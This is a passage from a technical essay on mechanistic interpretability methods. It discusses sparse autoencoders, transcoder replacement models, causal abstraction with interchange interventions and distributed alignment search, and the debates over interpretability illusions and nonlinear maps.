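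Removing the component before training also raised the share, to between 73 and 99.5% in the affected models. Still, only 44 to 68% of all latents reappeared in another run, so the dictionary as a whole was not unique. Some of this instability may be harmless. Shi and colleagues report a study in which the unstable latents mostly lay in subspaces that stayed the same between runs, so the SAEs had found different axes for the same information.

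Experiments with known features show that dictionaries can also be wrong. In one described by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions. Two types of SAE with 3,200 latents explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary. In the same setting, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the true directions. Whether an SAE finds the features can therefore depend on its type, and researchers can't run this check on a language model because they don't know its true features.

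### The strong feature hypothesis

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would not only reconstruct a network's activations well but also produce a complete list of the variables the network uses. A good enough SAE would do this if the strong feature hypothesis were true. Under this hypothesis, everything a network computes can be broken down into operations on features, each a direction with a specific function and usually a meaning people can understand.

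Lewis Smith (not the Smith who worked with Engels) challenged this view in 2024. As Engels and colleagues summarise his argument, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that some features are directions. Finding thousands of interpretable latents doesn't show that the rest of the activation has the same form.

A related objection is that a system can behave according to a rule without representing the rule anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early because of how it searches through moves, although its code contains no instruction to do so. If a language model's goals were tacit in this way, no dictionary of directions would contain them, however small its reconstruction error.

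A list of features is also at best the start of an explanation of meaning. If a model understands "dog" because its dog feature is active, one still has to explain what makes that feature mean "dog". That requires describing what activates the feature and what the rest of the network does with it.

Defenders can reply that the hypothesis combines two claims, that networks operate entirely on directions and that people can interpret those directions. If only the first were true, many latents would still look meaningless. Critics accept this distinction, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. One possible test is to look for a structure that clearly plays a part in an algorithm but can't be usefully described as separate directions. The calendar circles are a candidate if the hypothesis limits each feature to one dimension.

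Critics have also argued that there is no one true list of features, because larger and larger SAEs don't seem to settle on one. But the training objective can keep splitting features even when the true list is short, which weakens the argument. Shi and colleagues describe a case where the data came from two sources, yet a dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the objective than the best dictionary of two. The failure to settle may therefore be a result of the SAE rather than the network.

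The large number of interpretable latents is also weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it first appeared. Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of an SAE at their random starting values, or close to them, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. But an SAE with random directions did much worse than trained ones on a test of whether a few latents could control a known circuit in GPT-2. So training does find directions that matter, but a plausible description of a latent is poor evidence that its direction is one of them.

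SAEs can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false. In Norton's terms, the reconstruction x̂ is an approximation of the activation, and its error can be measured. Treating the latents as the variables of the computation replaces the network with an idealised one, which a small reconstruction error can't justify. Researchers don't need to treat the latents this way if they use them to form guesses about what a model might be doing and then test those guesses by other means.

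### Replacement models and error nodes

A stronger test of a dictionary is to compute with it. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, takes the input of a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output from a few active latents. Replacing all the neuron layers with transcoders produces a replacement model whose steps researchers can try to follow from latent to latent.

Ameisen and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues describe, built such a model with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent can contribute to the output of several later layers. To study one prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed and add a correction at each layer for the transcoder's error. The corrections appear as error nodes in a graph that links the words of the prompt to the output through the active latents. The adjusted model matches the original exactly on that prompt by construction, so it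 would still match if the transcoder were useless and the error nodes supplied everything it was meant to reproduce.

The share of influence that passes through error nodes is therefore more informative. In an 18-layer model with 10 million latents, 61% of the influence from input to output followed paths with no error nodes, and the remaining 39% is the figure in the table. With a separate transcoder for each layer and the same total size, only 37% of the influence followed paths with no error nodes.

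Most of this improvement seems to come from shorter paths. The average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. A second score, which measures how much of the influence at individual steps comes from sources other than error nodes, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. If that score were each step's chance of avoiding an error node, the share of paths with no error nodes would be 0.78^3.7, or about 40%, with separate transcoders and 0.80^2.3, or about 60%, with the cross-layer one. Both are close to the measured figures.

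A graph is guaranteed to match the model on the original prompt, so researchers have to test it by changing something. They can suppress or strengthen a latent's direction in the original model and check whether later latents and the output respond as the graph predicts. These predictions become less reliable for larger changes because error nodes keep their values from the original prompt. Suppose a layer's true output is 2a + 0.5a², where a is the strength of a latent, and the transcoder has learned only the 2a. On a prompt where a is 1, the error node contributes 0.5, and the graph and the network both give 2.5. If a is raised to 3, the graph still adds 0.5 and predicts 6.5, but the network gives 10.5. Fixed attention patterns cause the same kind of failure when the change makes the network attend to different words.

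A successful intervention supports the links it tests, but the rest of the graph may still depend on computation nobody has interpreted. Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how much error nodes matter in circuits built from SAEs. Removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform, while removing those for attention and neuron layers did less damage.

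## Matching an algorithm to a network by intervention

Researchers use an SAE to look for a network's variables without listing them in advance. They can also write down an algorithm that solves the task and look for each of its variables inside the network. Under the theory of causal abstraction, the algorithm counts as a correct simplified description of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

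A standard example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning in children and animals. Given four objects w, x, y and z, the answer is "true" if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. So (A, A, B, B) is true because both pairs match, (A, B, C, D) is true because neither does, and (A, B, C, C) is false because only the second pair does.

The obvious algorithm checks whether w = x (L) and whether y = z (R), and then checks whether L = R. One alternative computes only L and does the rest in a single step. Another copies w and does all the comparisons at the end. All three give the same answers, so we can't tell from a network's answers which of them, if any, it uses.

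### Swapping values between runs

An interchange intervention is a patch whose effect on the network's output is predicted by an algorithm. The experimenter runs the algorithm on a base input and a source input, then replaces one variable in the base run with its value from the source run. If the base is (A, A, B, B) and the source is (A, B, C, D), replacing L changes it from true to false while R stays true, so the answer becomes false. If some part of the network holds L, moving that part's activation from the source run into the base run should also make the network answer "false". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. On this task, guessing scores about 50%.

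*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network in which particular neurons hold L and R. In a simplified version, each input is 0 or 1, and two ReLU units compute p = ReLU(w − x) + ReLU(x − w), which is 0 if w = x and 1 otherwise. Two more units compute q from y and z in the same way. The output is |p − q|, and 0 means "true". Swapping p between runs is then the same as swapping L.

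Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose two neurons hold (p − q)/√2 and (p + q)/√2, which are p and q rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons are at 0 for the base above, and they are at 0 and 1.41 for the source. Swapping in the source's value for the first neuron changes nothing, and doing so for the second makes p and q both 1, so either way the network answers "true" instead of the predicted "false". But if the experimenter rotates the neurons' values back to p and q, swaps p alone and then reverses the rotation, the network answers "false".

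*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations at one layer. DAS rotates the activations for a base input and a source input, replaces some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

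They trained a three-layer ReLU network on hierarchical equality, representing each object as a random vector. The network solved the task perfectly, even for new objects. The table gives the accuracy of DAS with 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable.

| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and R | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| L only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
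| A copy of w | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Without a rotation, the best score for L and R in layer 1 was 0.73. The scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation, so they may be slightly too high. With 32 neurons per layer, the algorithm that computes only L scored 0.99. This doesn't conflict with the result for L and R, because a network that computes both variables also matches an algorithm that computes only one of them.

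Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the representation of L was just a copy of the objects by searching within it for a part that holds the identity of w. The search scored only 0.51. They ran the same test on a language model that classifies whether one sentence entails another. DAS had found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, but the representation of that variable could be split almost completely (0.97) into the identities of the two words. A perfect score therefore may not show whether a network has computed a relation or only stored the information needed to compute it.

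### An effect through an unused pathway

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their number helix to activations before patching it in, whereas DAS chooses directions for their effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that choosing directions this way can yield ones that work for the wrong reason. Patching along a direction has the intended effect only if the activations along it differ between the base and the source, and if changing them can change the output. A direction can get these properties from two unrelated parts of the network.

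Their toy example adapts easily to hierarchical equality. Suppose a layer uses three units to pass on p, the number that records whether w and x differ. Units 1 and 3 each hold a copy of p, and unit 2 is always 0. The next layer multiplies the three units by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so it receives p. Unit 1 is called disconnected because it varies with p but has no effect on the next layer, while unit 2 is called dormant because it never varies, although it would have an effect if it did. The experimenter patches along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines units 1 and 2.

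| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with w = x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source, with w ≠ x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base, patched along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Base, patched in unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The difference in unit 1 raises unit 2 to 0.5, which unit 2's weight of 2 multiplies to exactly 1. Both patches have the effect the algorithm predicts, although in one of them unit 3, which carries p in normal runs, keeps its old value.

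Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in layers of neurons, because many directions in those activations don't affect later layers. They found one in GPT-2 that seemed to encode a name's position, in a layer that earlier work had found contributes almost nothing to the task. To test for the illusion, they remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patch along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, they treat the original result as an illusion.

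*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by DAS's developers, argues that this test also rejects correct directions. The direction of unit 3, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the value passed on, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone produces only 20% of the original effect, even though unit 3 carries p.

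However, this figure depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its length of 0.45. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling the vector restores the whole effect. Rescaling does the same for the suspicious direction, so both pass the rescaled test. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct one keeps. Either way, the test can't identify the illusion in this toy network.

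Their broader argument doesn't rely on the 20%. Activations vary across inputs in many directions, and later layers may ignore some of them, so even a correct direction will usually have a part with no effect. Wu and colleagues regard the additional pathway as a fact about the network rather than an illusion. They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues had relied on changes in the gap between the two names' scores, but patches in the neuron layers produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, compared with the model's 91.6% accuracy on the original prompts.

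The two sides partly disagree about what a successful patch should establish. Both patches in the table support the claim that an experimenter can control the answer in the way the algorithm predicts, but only the patch in unit 3 uses the network's normal route for passing on p. Checking whether the patched activations look natural wouldn't distinguish the two patches, because (0, 0, 1) never occurs in a normal run either. Resetting unit 2 to zero after the patch would distinguish them, because it cancels the effect of one patch and leaves the effect of the other intact. To do this in a real network, the experimenter would first have to find out which directions are normally inactive.

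### Any algorithm in any network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map between network and algorithm to be a rotation, or even linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit in which one unit computes L and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Only the second unit affects the output, and no unit computes R. But the answer is true exactly when L = R, so a nonlinear map can recover R by checking whether L equals the answer. Under this map, the circuit matches an algorithm that computes L and R and then compares them. To change L from true to false while keeping R true, the experimenter has to write "false" into the answer unit. The map therefore performs the algorithm's comparison step, which the circuit never carries out.

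Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps something like this is almost always possible. Their theorem has five premises:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
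3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

If all five premises hold, each layer has an invertible map, and under these maps the network matches the algorithm on every interchange intervention. Sutter and colleagues consider the premises reasonable. They prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding, but accept that the third can fail in theory.

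The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so for (A, A, B, B) the map can put "L is true" in one coordinate and a record of the input in the others. After the swap, that coordinate holds "L is false" while the others still encode (A, A, B, B). No input produces this combination, so the map can send it to any activation that makes the network answer "false", and the third premise guarantees that one exists. The map, rather than the network, then computes the effect of changing L.

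In experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a small reversible neural network as the map. On a trained hierarchical equality network, the algorithm with L and R scored close to 100% at all three layers, without the sharp drop after layer 1 seen under DAS. On a network with random weights, which can't do the task, the same algorithm still scored over 80%. The algorithm that copies w stayed near 50%, probably because the map was too small.

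They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm that uses the order of the names matched randomly initialised models of every size almost perfectly. The two smallest models don't learn this task even when fully trained. A near-perfect match is therefore possible even without the theorem's fifth premise, that the network solves the task.

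### What linearity rules out

A rotation is too limited to act as a lookup table for every input, because in 16 dimensions it has only 120 free parameters and the same rotation has to work for every pair of inputs. If L and R aren't already separate in the activations, there may be no rotation that makes the swaps work. The claim that the network implements the algorithm under a rotation can therefore be false, as it was at layer 3, where DAS scored 0.50.

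In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. The linear map scored close to perfectly only once the model was fully trained, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This is what we would expect if the linear score reflects something the model has learned.

Still, rotations become more flexible as layers get wider. In 4,096 dimensions, a rotation has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that DAS did no better than chance in small random networks, but beat chance when the hidden layer was far wider than the input. Interpreting a high score from a linear map therefore also requires a comparison with an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can partly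 learn the task.

Linear maps can also give misleading results in trained models. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but affects nothing. The model already has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron with this direction, so that swapping the subject's gender through the map changes "is" to "are". The model normally uses this direction, unlike unit 2 in the toy network, but it uses it for verb number rather than gender.

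Running the model without a patch would show that it does not follow this rule, because it still writes "the woman next to the counter is". That check would not expose a false account of how the model follows a rule that its answers do fit. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS found such spurious combinations in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

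### A board that became linear and a code that did not

If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear search will miss it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the moves of Othello games, tracks the board in a way that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The paper had labelled each square as black, white or empty. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the study described in the opening section, Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and linear probes could then read the board. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the accuracy of such probes rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last.

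The relabelling works because a piece is "mine" when its colour matches that of the player to move. If c is the piece's colour and t is the player's, with +1 for black and −1 for white, then the product m = ct is 1 when the piece is "mine". If the network stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe cannot recover the piece's colour, because c = mt and no linear probe can compute a product. A nonlinear probe can, but its success would hide the simpler description in terms of m.

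Interventions support the new labels. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square to the residual stream, the model's predicted legal moves changed to fit the altered board. But separate directions for each square may not be the best description. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that these directions share a structure in which squares and colours are distinct components.

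No relabelling of this kind is known for the "onion" codes that Csordás and colleagues describe in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time, to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, learned onion codes, which store tokens from different positions at different magnitudes instead of in different directions. Larger networks, with 128 units or more, learned a separate linear subspace for each position.

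A simplified version has two symbols, A = +1 and B = −1, with the first position multiplied by 1 and the second by 0.1. The four possible sequences then lie on a line:

| Sequence | Stored number |
|---|---|
| BB | −1.1 |
| BA | −0.9 |
| AB | 0.9 |
| AA | 1.1 |

The number's sign gives the first symbol. The second symbol alternates between B and A along the line, so no single threshold can separate A from B. Subtracting the first symbol's contribution and taking the sign of what remains still recovers the second. DAS can't swap the second symbol alone, because swapping the number replaces both symbols. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the second symbol separately.

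But unlike the flexible maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, the rule for reading an onion code is short and works for every sequence without a lookup table. This suggests that unrestricted maps are a problem because they can memorise, not because they are nonlinear. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that nobody has yet found a nonlinear code for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

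### Prediction as a way out

One way to limit memorisation is to report a map's complexity alongside its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who studied probes never agreed on how to weigh the two against each other. They suggest also looking at generalisation. A nonlinear map they tested had low accuracy on sentences with names it had not seen in training, which is good evidence that it had memorised its training examples.

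Geiger, Harding and Icard build their account of computational explanation on this idea. They accept the theorem's conclusion in a minimal sense, in which a network implements an algorithm if some map between the two lets an experimenter use the algorithm to control the network. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. In their view, a good explanation should also predict how the network will behave on untested inputs and after further training.

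Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with pictures of shapes and faces. If the child does this by judging whether each pair matches and then comparing the judgements, they should also succeed with pairs of arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. If a network works the same way, the part that holds R should record whether two arrows match, as it did for faces. A lookup table made for faces has no entries for arrows. The method that Huang, Tao and colleagues used to predict correct answers on unfamiliar inputs shows that this kind of test can be useful in practice.

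Requiring maps to be accurate on new inputs seems to me the best answer to the theorem, because it excludes lookup tables without assuming that every code is linear. It is less precise than allowing only rotations, since someone has to choose the new inputs and decide how much accuracy is enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between kinds of system and task.

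Generalisation doesn't settle the dispute about illusions, however. In the three-unit network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes on exactly the source's value of p for any pair of inputs, including new ones, so this linear direction would score 100% without any memorisation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each variable. To find out that unit 3 carries p, researchers have to examine how the units vary and affect one another in runs without interventions.
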